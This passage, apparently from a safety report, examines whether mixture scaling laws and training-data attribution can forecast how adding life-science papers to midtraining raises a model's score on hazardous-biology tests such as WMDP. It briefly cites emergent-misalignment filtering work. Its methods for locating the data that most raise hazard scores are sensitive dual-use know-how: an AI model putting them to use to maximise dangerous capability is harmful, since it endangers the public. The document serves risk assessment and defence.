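Dai and Zheng compared several laws on 64 models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture of 17 sources. On held-out mixtures, their own law had an average relative error of 1.5%, the additive law 2.2% and the exponential law 7.0%. In units of loss, the exponential law's error was close to the additive law's (0.059 against 0.052), so its large relative errors were probably on texts with low loss.

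Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, also start from competition for capacity, but divide the data into hidden topics instead of named sources:

$$L=C+\sum_{i}\frac{K_i}{q_i^{\,\alpha_i}N^{\beta_i}}\qquad q_i=\sum_j p_{ij}\,r_j$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the proportion of topic $i$ in source $j$, which the fit estimates, so $q_i$ is the topic's share of the whole mixture. Multiplying $q_i$ by model size lets the effect of data vary with scale.

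Their experiments resemble the running example more closely than most, because they varied the mixture only in a final phase of 20 billion tokens after ordinary pretraining. They fitted the law to six model sizes and 11 mixtures, and it predicted a larger model's losses better than the laws from Ye's and Shukor's groups did. They then used it to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for each token. The model's weighted average over seven benchmarks was 53.2%, compared with 52.6% for the mixture from Shukor's laws and 49.6% for one designed by hand. The gain over the hand-designed mixture is more convincing than the small lead over Shukor's laws.

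### RegMix and the ranking assumption

A developer can also predict a mixture's loss without a formula. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models of 1 million parameters each on random mixtures of 17 sources. They then fitted LightGBM, a general-purpose regression program that combines many decision trees, to predict the loss from each source's share of the mixture. Together, the small models took about 2% of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter model.

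The method assumes that if one mixture beats another in small models, it also does so in large ones, which Liu's group call rank invariance. They tested this on 64 unseen mixtures with 1-billion-parameter models trained on 25 times as many tokens as the small ones. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97, but both were based on loss on web pages, which is an easy target for a tiny model. In *Olmix*, the correlation was only 0.73 for small models of the same size. Li, Gu and Zhang also found that the best mixture changed with scale, containing more reference and academic text and less code and mathematics for larger models.

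A follow-up, *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), uses the losses recorded throughout each small run and allows the mixture to change during training. Its regression takes the current loss as an input, which would suit data added late in training. Its schedules, chosen using only 128 small models, beat the original method's fixed mixture on average over 13 benchmarks. Like the original, it optimises the loss on one collection of web pages.

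Even a perfect ranking would be of limited use for forecasting a hazard, because it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

### A law for continued pretraining

Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, studied models that have already finished pretraining. They continued training Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on mixtures of general text and text from one domain. The six domains included chemistry and medicine. Their law for the loss on domain text is

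$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}}+\frac{C}{(r+\epsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

where $r$ is the domain's share and $D$ counts only the tokens of the continued training. The data term grows with the share, so longer training helps more when the mixture contains more domain text. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the share is zero. Across the six domains, the fitted law explained about 98% of the variation in domain loss.

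Que's group also added a term for how easily a model learns a domain, so that they wouldn't have to fit a new law for each one. They estimate it from the model's initial loss on the domain and how fast that loss falls early in training. A law fitted to four domains then predicted the losses on the other two, using about 1% of the training compute usually needed for a new domain. A developer could try the same with a short run on hazardous biology, although nobody has tested whether a law fitted to ordinary chemistry and medicine would predict the loss there.

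In midtraining, unlike in most of these experiments, the learning rate falls quickly. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a law that uses the learning-rate schedule and the difference between the old and new data to predict the loss at any step. Ye and colleagues' exponential law also fitted continued pretraining, but they tested this only on a 70-million-parameter model, using four mixtures with Python code.

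### From loss to accuracy

To forecast a test score, the developer needs a second formula that converts loss to accuracy. The usual choice is a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that Magnusson and colleagues also fitted:

$$\text{Acc}(L)=b+\frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here $b$ is the score from guessing, $b+a$ is the ceiling, $L_0$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and $k$ sets the steepness. Fitting the curve takes little compute, because every saved checkpoint from a single run provides a loss and an accuracy.

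Li and colleagues replace the single loss with a weighted sum of losses on more than 200 held-out texts, since an exam such as MMLU requires several abilities. They fitted the weights to 80 checkpoints and predicted accuracy on 20 others with low error on all 14 benchmarks they tried. The low error is less impressive than it sounds, because there were more weights than checkpoints, so many different sets of weights would fit equally well, and the 20 test checkpoints came from the same collection as the other 80. Neither set included a model trained on a lot of unfamiliar text.

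The sigmoid magnifies errors in its middle section, whatever its inputs. Suppose guessing scores 25%, the ceiling is 85%, $L_0$ is 2.00 and $k$ is 10. The table shows the effect of predicting a loss that is 0.02 too low.

| True loss | True accuracy (%) | Predicted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| 2.00 | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| 1.50 | 84.6 | 84.7 |

In the middle row, a 1% error in the loss becomes a three-point error in accuracy. At the two ends, the same error barely affects accuracy, but the test also gives little information about the model there. This magnification of error may partly explain why Magnusson and colleagues' extrapolations worked no better than ranking small models.

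### Raising the share from 0% to 4%

If the life-science papers have a share $w$ and every existing source shrinks in proportion, the exponential law for the loss on a held-out biology text simplifies to

$$L(w)=c+\big(L(0)-c\big)e^{-gw}\qquad g=\bar t-t_{\text{papers}}$$

where $\bar t$ is the average of the existing sources' constants, weighted by their old shares. The number $g$ compares the papers with the text they displace. If the existing mixture already teaches biology as well as the papers do, $g$ is zero and so is the uplift.

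The following values are invented. Let the loss without the papers be 2.00, the part that no mixture can remove 1.50, and $g$ 2. At a share of 4%, the loss is

$$1.50+0.50\times e^{-0.08}\approx 1.96$$

With the sigmoid from the table above, accuracy on the biology questions rises from 55.0% to 60.7%, an uplift of 5.7 points.

The papers lower the loss by only 0.038, about the same as the average error of Ye and colleagues' law on code. Even with an error of 0.02, the forecast uplift could be anything from 2.8 to 8.5 points. The developer also has to predict the loss without the papers, since that model doesn't exist either. The two mixtures share 96% of their text, so the law could plausibly be wrong by the same amount for both, in which case much of the error would cancel. But a forecast of uplift depends on the difference between two similar mixtures, and published tests give the error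 only for single mixtures.

### Shares near zero

Four percent is a small share by the standards of these experiments, and the hazardous papers alone might be only 0.04% of the mixture. Shukor and colleagues kept every source above a minimum share such as 10%. Li and colleagues raised or lowered each source's share by a fifth, so a source at 10% moved between 8% and 12%. Que and colleagues included runs with no domain text, but the next smallest share they tested was 10%. Dai and Zheng had to leave out observations with a share of zero when fitting formulas that divide by the share, including their own.

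When hazardous text is a small share of the mixture, the predicted uplift depends largely on the choice of formula. The exponential law is almost straight near zero, so the first 1% of papers helps about as much as the next 1%. The additive law is very steep near zero if $\gamma_j$ is below one, so the first small amount of a source helps much more than the same amount added later. The filtering experiments suggest that small amounts of hazardous text have a disproportionately large effect. If so, an exponential law fitted mostly to large shares would underestimate the uplift from small ones.

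Que and colleagues' law can take either shape. Suppose two versions with $\gamma = 0.5$ give the same loss at shares of 0% and 10%. About 53% of the fall in loss between those shares has happened by 4% if $\epsilon$ is 0.1, compared with 94% if $\epsilon$ is 0.001. Runs at higher shares would help to choose between the versions, but it would be best to train at low shares directly. In their larger experiment, Ye and colleagues repeatedly halved each source's share from the maximum available, a design that would also suit a hazard forecast.

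### Coarse sources

A mixture law treats each source as uniform. It uses one constant for all life-science papers, whether they concern crop genetics or virus transmission, and that constant describes the average paper in the fitting runs. If a later batch contains more virology, the fit no longer applies, even if life-science papers still make up 4% of the mixture.

One solution is to split the papers with a hazard classifier and treat the flagged and unflagged papers as two sources. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the flagged papers in the running example came to 217 million tokens, or 0.43% of the planned phase. Measuring their effect at a 10% share of a 5-billion-token run would require training on each flagged paper more than twice, but Shukor and colleagues' law assumes that no text repeats. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies scarce text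 that is repeated in training, and found that a formula treating all tokens as interchangeable fails completely.

The hidden topics in Li and colleagues' law offer another way to separate hazardous from benign text. Suppose that virology makes up 5% of the papers and 0.1% of the existing mixture. Adding the papers at a share of 4% raises virology's share to about 0.3%. If $\alpha_i$ is 0.25, the virology term in the loss falls by 24%. If the existing mixture already contained 1% virology, the same papers would lower the term by only about 4%. The law therefore accounts for how much virology is already in the training data, which the developer needs to consider. However, its derivation assumes that each topic's share changes only slightly, and in the first example virology's share nearly triples. The fit also finds topics by how they affect the loss, so none of them has to correspond to a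 hazard. Li and colleagues got the best predictions with just five topics for the whole corpus.

### Knowledge that appears abruptly

All of these laws are smooth, meaning a slightly larger share gives a slightly lower loss. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, knowledge of individual facts did not change smoothly. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer in varied sentences, and a fact counted as learned if the model completed a sentence about it exactly. The models ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

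Larger models also showed a threshold. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% or less of the training mixture, but got 80% of the facts right when they made up 40%. Gu's group saw similar jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

They also tested how well smooth curves extrapolate to lower shares. For a 70-million-parameter model, they measured how many training steps it took to learn 40% of the facts at shares of 30% and above, then fitted a power law and an exponential curve to the results. At a share of 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as the power law predicted and more than twice as many as the exponential curve predicted, so both curves overestimated how fast it would learn. A developer who had fitted only shares below the threshold would make the opposite and more dangerous mistake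 of underestimating learning above it, because the coming jump would not be visible in the data.

From the competition for capacity, Gu and colleagues also derive a formula for the threshold. If the loss on the web text falls with model size as a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

$$f_{\text{min}}\propto\frac{1}{N^{\alpha+1}}$$

The measured exponent was 1.15, close to the 1.28 the theory predicted. If it held at larger sizes, a 32-billion-parameter model could learn facts about six times rarer than those a 7-billion-parameter model can learn. A fact that appears in a few dozen of the 480,000 papers could be too rare for the proxy to learn but not for the planned model.

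Another experiment is even harder to reconcile with a law based on shares. A 410-million-parameter model had learned almost no biographies, so Gu's group trained it again on a random subset of them at the same overall share. With half of the biographies discarded, the model got 37% of the facts right, because it read each remaining biography twice as often. A mixture law would give the same prediction in both cases. The effect also appeared with real Wikipedia biographies. In continued pretraining with their share fixed at 10%, discarding half of them quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. A small set of papers that repeats one laboratory method could therefore teach more of that method than a larger and more varied collection.

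Test scores may still change smoothly, because WMDP's biology questions draw on many facts with different frequencies, and each fact may have its own threshold. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less apparent in varied data for this reason. In Dai and Zheng's theory, smooth curves likewise come from adding up many skills that a model either learns or doesn't. A mixture law is therefore more likely to correctly predict the average score on a broad exam than whether the model will know one critical step of a dangerous procedure.

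### No published law for a dangerous capability

Nobody appears to have published a mixture law fitted to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Most mixture laws predict loss on ordinary text, and the 14 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' work cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The laws' accuracy on those targets may not carry over to hazardous skills. Chen and colleagues' survey of data mixing lists limited transfer between data domains, objectives, models and validation sets as a problem for the whole field.

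A developer could fit its own law around the share of papers it plans to use. The paired design in the previous section already includes runs on a 7-billion-parameter model with shares of 0%, 4% and 40%. Adding 1%, 2%, 8% and 16% would take four more runs of 5 billion tokens each, or about 720 GPU-hours in total at the training speed in *Olmo 3*. The developer would fit the curve to the loss on the correct answers to the biology questions. The 4% share would lie well inside the fitted range, and the extra runs could reveal a sharp jump between neighbouring shares. The step to 32 billion parameters would remain the weak point, because the developer would have no third model size to check a line drawn through the first two.

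## Can training-data attribution forecast the effect of data not yet used?

Training-data attribution gives each paper its own score for its effect on a chosen set of questions, whereas a mixture scaling law uses one set of constants for a whole batch of life-science papers. The best attribution method predicts the effect of small changes to the data almost perfectly over short stretches of training, but it has failed over long ones. Nobody appears to have used it to forecast the total effect of a large addition. Attribution is more promising for finding influential papers that a hazard classifier would pass as harmless.

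### A little more weight

Influence functions are an old tool from robust statistics that *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) brought to deep learning. They start from the question of how the trained model would differ if one document had counted slightly more. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on document $z$, and suppose training finds the parameters $\theta$ that minimise $\bar L(\theta)$, the average loss over all $n$ documents. Giving one document a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum:

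$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\big[\bar L(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\big]$$

Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, here the model's average loss on a set of hazard questions, which researchers call the query. The influence of $z$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\epsilon$ grows from zero:

$$I(z)=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ measures how the document's loss changes with each parameter, so it determines the direction in which training on the document moves the model. The gradient $\nabla f(\hat\theta)$ measures the same thing for the loss on the hazard questions. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply raise the loss on the other documents. A negative score means that more weight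 on the document would lower the loss on the hazard questions, so the model would get better at them.

Take a model with only two parameters. Let the query gradient be (1, 2), and let the Hessian have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Paper A has the gradient (2, 1) and paper B has (3, 0.5). Dividing each gradient by the diagonal gives (0.5, 1) for A and (0.75, 0.5) for B, so

$$I(A)=-(1\times0.5+2\times1)=-2.5\qquad I(B)=-(1\times0.75+2\times0.5)=-1.75$$

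Without the Hessian, both papers would get the same score, because each gradient has a dot product of 4 with the query gradient. B has less influence because its gradient is mostly along the first parameter, which the existing data tightly constrains.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. The derivation also assumes that training reached a unique minimum, which large models don't reach. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes, researchers usually handle these problems by replacing the Hessian with a simpler matrix that has no negative curvature and adding a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible. EK-FAC, the best-known approximation for language models, builds this matrix one layer at a time from pairs of much smaller matrices.

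### Documents the model has not seen

Nothing in the formula requires the model to have trained on $z$. The developer only has to compute the document's gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass. Adding a document amounts to giving it the weight $1/n$, so the predicted change in the query is

$$f(\text{with }z)-f(\text{without }z)\approx\frac{1}{n}I(z)$$

*CUPID* (2025), a method for choosing training data for robots, calls this the add-one-in influence and uses it to select newly collected data. With 1,000 documents in the training set, adding paper A would lower the loss on the hazard questions by about 0.0025. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that adding and removing a document have equal and opposite effects in this approximation. This holds only for very small changes, but it lets researchers use removal experiments as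 evidence about additions.

With a fixed token budget, the papers also displace other text. If $A$ is the set of added documents and $R$ the set that makes way for them, the forecast is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{z\in A}I(z)-\sum_{z\in R}I(z)\Big]$$

A developer who scored only the papers would overlook the second sum and would credit them with gains that the old text also provided.

### Cheaper methods and a more exact one

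The related method that needs the least compute leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients, which gives the first-order effect of a single training step on the document. TRAK compresses each gradient into a short vector by random projection, applies a simpler correction for curvature and averages the results over several trained models. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, averages the gradients of some example questions and finds candidate documents with similar gradients at several checkpoints. The same search would work for dangerous capabilities, although LESS was designed to find data for skills the developer wants.

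All of these methods look at one or a few snapshots of the model. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) introduced in *MAGIC*, differentiates through the entire training run instead. It multiplies each document's loss by a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and calculates how the final query loss would respond to a small change in that weight:

1. Train the model, saving enough intermediate states to reconstruct every step.
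2. At the end, compute how the query loss depends on the final parameters.
3. Go back one step. Work out how each document in that step's batch affected the query loss through the update, and add the result to the document's score.
4. Work out how the query loss depends on the model's state before that step, and repeat from step 3 until the start of training.

The result is exact for an infinitesimal change in the weights. Calculating it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each query needs its own backward pass. The average loss on WMDP's biology questions counts as one query, so a hazard forecast needs only one pass. Scoring each question separately would need 1,273 passes, but *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows how to approximate many queries from a few passes over well-chosen combinations of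 them.

MAGIC computes derivatives through a completed training run, but in principle the developer can apply it to new papers before they influence the model. The developer places the papers in the batches with a weight of zero, so they have no effect on the model, but the derivative with respect to their weights still exists. Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method only on removals, so its accuracy for additions remains an open question.

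### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers check attribution methods by removing data and retraining. For the most common measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and retrain the model once on each. They then compare the observed loss $f$ on the query with the loss $\hat f$ that the attribution scores predict:

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big[\hat f(S_1),\dots,\hat f(S_M)\big],\big[f(S_1),\dots,f(S_M)\big]\Big)$$

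Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two lists. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods this way on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With 400 retrained models, MAGIC scored 0.98 and EK-FAC 0.26. SOURCE, which approximates MAGIC by dividing training into a few segments, scored 0.39. TrackStar, which compresses gradients to handle pretraining corpora, scored 0.18.

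A high LDS is weaker evidence than it seems that a method can forecast the effect of new data. The score measures only how well a method ranks subsets, so a method could score perfectly and still get the size of each effect wrong by a factor of a hundred. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit on the same plot. The score also depends on how much data the researchers remove. MAGIC's was nearly perfect at 1% and lower at 20%. The removed data is also a random sample with a bit of everything in it, while a planned addition is a large block of text on one subject.

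### Arithmetic from scratch

The tests above fine-tuned models that had already learned the language. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on models acquiring a new skill, which is closer to what a hazard forecast needs. The models had 86 million and 152 million parameters and were trained from scratch on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures in words, and traces of computer code. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply, and the test consisted of 200 problems of the missing kind.

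Attribution over the whole run failed. In the 86-million-parameter model, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, more than a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold, and 44.7% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Lee and colleagues then capped the quantity at each step, which made the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another. With 12 retrained subsets per seed, neither result differs clearly from zero.

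Attribution worked far better over short windows of training. The researchers took a saved checkpoint of the 152-million-parameter model, trained it for 100 more steps on new text, and computed attribution scores for only those steps. They did this at four stages of training, each time checking the scores against 48 models retrained without a random 1% of the text.

| Stage | Test problems solved at the start | LDS |
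|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

The first row is encouraging for forecasting dangerous capabilities. The scores correctly predicted which text would lower the model's loss on the solutions, even though the model couldn't solve any of the problems. But the scores predicted loss, not success. Accuracy changed by only a few problems within any window and jumped later, so the scores didn't predict when the jump would happen.

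The windows also have to be short. With 256 sequences per step, the smaller model's LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. LDS was also low with small batches, at 0.08 for 64 sequences per step, though the researchers couldn't fully separate the effects of batch size and number of steps.

Gradient dot products did badly even on short windows, with an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same retrained models. They still ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, which looks sensible, so a developer who checked the scores only by reading the top-ranked documents would probably have trusted them.

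### Single documents and families of documents

Even the accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. Lee and colleagues divided the text into blocks of 512 tokens and scored the same blocks in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The rank correlation between runs never exceeded 0.09, and the most influential 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as two random selections would. A ranking of individual papers from a proxy run would therefore be of little use for predicting which papers will matter most in the planned run.

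The pattern across families was much more stable. Worked examples and isolated facts were repeatedly more than twice as common among the most influential blocks as in the training text. To test whether these families were actually more useful, the researchers deleted one family at a time, trained for eight passes over the remaining text, and repeated each experiment with three seeds. In the table, a share of 1 means that a family is as common among the extreme scores as in the training text.

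| Text removed | Share of most helpful 5% | Share of most harmful 5% | Problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Procedures in words | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

The four arithmetic families rank in the same order by influence as by damage, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The figure for web text is not comparable, because removing some of that text raised the share of arithmetic. Worked examples have the same format as the test, which may explain part of their importance.

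The two middle columns show why it is hard to forecast uplift from scores. The influential families are equally common among the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score is close to zero. Adding up the scores for worked examples would have suggested that they hardly mattered, although the model learned nothing without them. The spread of a family's scores was a better guide to its importance than the sum, but it doesn't show whether the family raises or lowers accuracy, or by how much.

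Randomness in training also affects how influence should be defined, because the same data can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how a document changes the distribution of possible models. It measures changes in the mean and variance, as well as the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance outcomes have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, one example had the largest effect on the mean and another had the largest effect on the distribution as a whole. Removing the second example shifted the mean only modestly but made the model's predictions far more uncertain.

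The uplift of a mixture is a difference between two means, so the developer could estimate it by averaging scores over several seeds, but the developer will release only one model. If added data widens the spread of hazard scores without changing their average, that one model is more likely to cross a danger threshold. Mlodozeniec and colleagues demonstrated their method only on small networks, so it is unclear how often added data has this effect in language models. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate differentiation through a long training run even when the loss has many minima. This is a better justification for influence functions than their original derivation.

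### Retraining tests on larger models

Quirke and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the running example. They fine-tuned the most strongly filtered 7-billion-parameter model from O'Brien's group on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the hazard-related text that accompanies WMDP. They used MAGIC to score every token, with the filtered set of WMDP biology questions as the query. When they retrained the model without the most influential 10% of tokens, the loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

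This shows that attribution can find the text that matters for a hazard test in a model of realistic size, but not that the scores predict how much the model gains from all 130 million tokens. At the stated batch size, the run took about 1,000 steps, which is longer than the windows over which attribution failed in the arithmetic experiments. But the learning rate was 20 times lower, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters.

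*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a likely explanation. The paper compares scores from methods that follow the training run against the real effect of leaving one example out of one step. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the rank correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.67 when the learning rate was lowered from 0.000006 to 0.0000005. Larger training steps add larger errors, which accumulate until training ends. Midtraining usually ends with a very low learning rate, so scores for the last papers in the phase should be more reliable than scores for the first. Deng and colleagues also found that many methods assume a simpler optimiser than the one developers use. Correcting this for GPT-2 raised the correlation from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84.

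Ordinary influence functions have done worse when researchers used their scores to adjust training data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to pick the most helpful and most harmful 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then doubled their weight or deleted them. The effects were weak, no more reliable than those of random examples, and sometimes went the wrong way. Rewriting the answers in the selected examples had much larger effects than rewriting random ones, so the scores had found examples that mattered in some way. But a forecast must predict the effect of adding text unchanged, and the scores failed at that. Factual knowledge may be easier to trace than a behaviour such as declining to answer.

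Tracing a fact to its training documents is harder when many documents teach it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents taught each one. When one document taught each fact, TRAK found it about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents did, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. A simple keyword search did well throughout. TRAK and EK-FAC missed documents partly because a model's gradient almost vanishes on tokens it already predicts confidently, including those that state the fact. Correcting for this and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the success rate by 35 to 72 percentage points.

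A developer scoring new papers may not want that correction. If the model already predicts a sentence confidently, training on it will change the model little, so a score near zero is right.

### Why the scores do not add up

All the formulas above give the effect of a single document, assuming everything else stays the same. The forecast for 480,000 papers adds up these individual effects, and the total can be far off even if each one is correct.

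One reason is redundancy. The first paper on a laboratory method may teach the model a good deal, while the fortieth teaches it almost nothing, yet all forty get a high score from a model that has read none of them. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second-order term to correct for this. If $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$ and $u_S$ is the sum of these vectors over the added group $S$, the predicted change is

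$$\hat\Delta(S)=-\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S$$

where $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the query loss. The first term is the usual sum. The second compares every pair of documents and grows when they push the model in the same direction.

Suppose each paper has a first-order effect of −0.001 on the hazard loss, and each pair of near-duplicates has an interaction of 0.00001. For $m$ near-duplicates, the formula becomes $-0.001m+0.000005m^2$.

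| Papers added | Sum of single effects | With interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 near-duplicates | −0.010 | −0.0095 |
| 100 near-duplicates | −0.100 | −0.050 |
| 10 near-duplicates on each of 10 unrelated topics | −0.100 | −0.095 |
| 200 near-duplicates | −0.200 | 0 |

The two groups of 100 papers have the same total score, but the varied group lowers the loss almost twice as much. In the last row, the corrected formula predicts that 200 papers have no effect, which is absurd, since the first 100 lowered the loss by 0.05. The second-order term improves forecasts for moderately sized groups, but it too becomes invalid for very large ones.

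Summed influences therefore usually overestimate the effect of adding data. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that, in simple models, they correlated well with the real effect of removing a group but consistently underestimated it. The paper expects them to overestimate the effect of adding one. For a safety forecast, overestimating is better than underestimating. Redundancy also makes influence scores less useful for selecting data. When Heo and colleagues chose fine-tuning examples for an 8-billion-parameter model, the standard scores did worse than random selection. With the interaction term, their method gave the best results on five of seven tasks.

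Documents can also reinforce each other. A paper that defines a technique may make a later paper on its use much more informative, and a single score for each document can't capture this. *Simfluence* (2023) therefore proposes simulating the whole training run, so that the effect of an example can depend on which others the model has trained on and in what order.

The model also changes during training. The scores come from gradients at one checkpoint or along one run, and training on 2 billion tokens of biology would change those gradients. This matters most when knowledge appears abruptly once its share of the data passes a threshold, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies. Just below the threshold, giving any one biography slightly more weight has almost no effect, so the sum of the scores would be small. But a larger share of biographies would push the model over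 the threshold. The forecast would then be too low, which is a more dangerous error than being too high.

### Scoring the life-science papers

In the running example, the developer could start with the 7-billion-parameter model from just before midtraining. The query would be the loss on the correct answers to the biology questions minus the average loss on the wrong ones, so that a paper doesn't score well for its vocabulary alone. At the training speed reported in *Olmo 3*, computing gradients for all 2 billion tokens would take about 72 GPU-hours. Approximating the Hessian and scoring a sample of the displaced text would add to that time.

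MAGIC should be more accurate, but it is reliable only over a short stretch of training. If each step used 4 million tokens, the planned phase would take 12,500 steps, and a 100-step window would cover less than 1% of it. One window would contain about 3,800 of the papers if they made up 4% of the text, or about 38,000 at 40%, their share in the concentrated proxy runs. Training through the window would take 14 GPU-hours, and attribution would take 43 to 72. Checking the scores against 48 retrained windows, as Lee and colleagues did, would take another 690 GPU-hours, almost as much as a pair of proxy runs that measures the papers' combined effect directly.

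Attribution is a poor substitute for proxy runs, but it can help a developer choose which ones to do. The developer would group the papers by subject, such as virology, cell culture, protein chemistry and crop genetics, and compare how often each group appears among the extreme scores. Group averages are also more likely than single scores to hold with a different random seed.

Families that the hazard classifier cleared but that strongly influence the hazard questions deserve the closest look. A manual on keeping cells alive might be one. Families with many flags but little influence suggest that the flag count overstates the risk. Some evidence suggests that influence can compete with a classifier at finding harmful data. Quirke and colleagues describe an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general. Filtering the data by attribution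 reduced the bad behaviour as much as filtering with a leading harm classifier did, and sometimes more.

A high attribution score doesn't prove that a paper contains hazardous knowledge. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a document may be influential because it shares some other feature with the query, and that evaluations on pretraining data have not checked for this. For example, a review article that ends with multiple-choice questions could score highly because of its format. This is a real concern with WMDP, where false papers on hazardous biology also raised scores.

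The developer can settle such cases with two more proxy runs, one that leaves out the suspicious family and one that leaves out the same number of tokens from randomly chosen papers. Both runs fill the gap with the same harmless text. If the hazard score rises less in the first run than in the second, by more than chance would explain, the family contributes to the uplift, regardless of how the classifier labeled it.

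## Which dangerous-capability evaluations can be forecast from data at all?

The methods described so far predict a loss or a score on written questions, because training text affects these most directly. Dangerous-capability evaluations also include hacking tasks, biology tasks that a model does with software, and trials in which people attempt laboratory work with a model's help. Results on these three depend less on the training text and more on the model's programming skill, its post-training and the people who use it. A developer can reasonably hope to forecast how 2 billion tokens of life-science papers would affect a biology exam score, but has little hope of forecasting how they would affect a laboratory trial.

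### From recalled facts to laboratory work

Scores on tests of factual recall depend most directly on the facts in the training text. In the completion version of WMDP's biology questions, the model can't compare the four answers side by side, and training on a paper that states the fact can directly raise the score. O'Brien and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 46.3% on this version and 72.4% on the full multiple-choice test.

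In a multiple-choice exam, the model only has to pick out the right answer. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio makes this harder by offering four to ten statements per question and giving credit only if the model selects all the correct ones and no others. With four statements, a random selection is right about one time in 15. SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers general laboratory biology.

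The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) use the same format to test troubleshooting, including working out why an experiment failed. According to Meta, ProtocolQA questions change or remove a step in a published laboratory protocol, and the model has to explain how to correct the resulting failure. A paper may contain the relevant facts, but the model has to apply them to a situation the paper doesn't describe.

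In agentic evaluations, the model uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. The table gives recent results. The biology scores are the best among 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested. The cyber scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of what was then its most capable released model.

| Evaluation | What it tests | Best score (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
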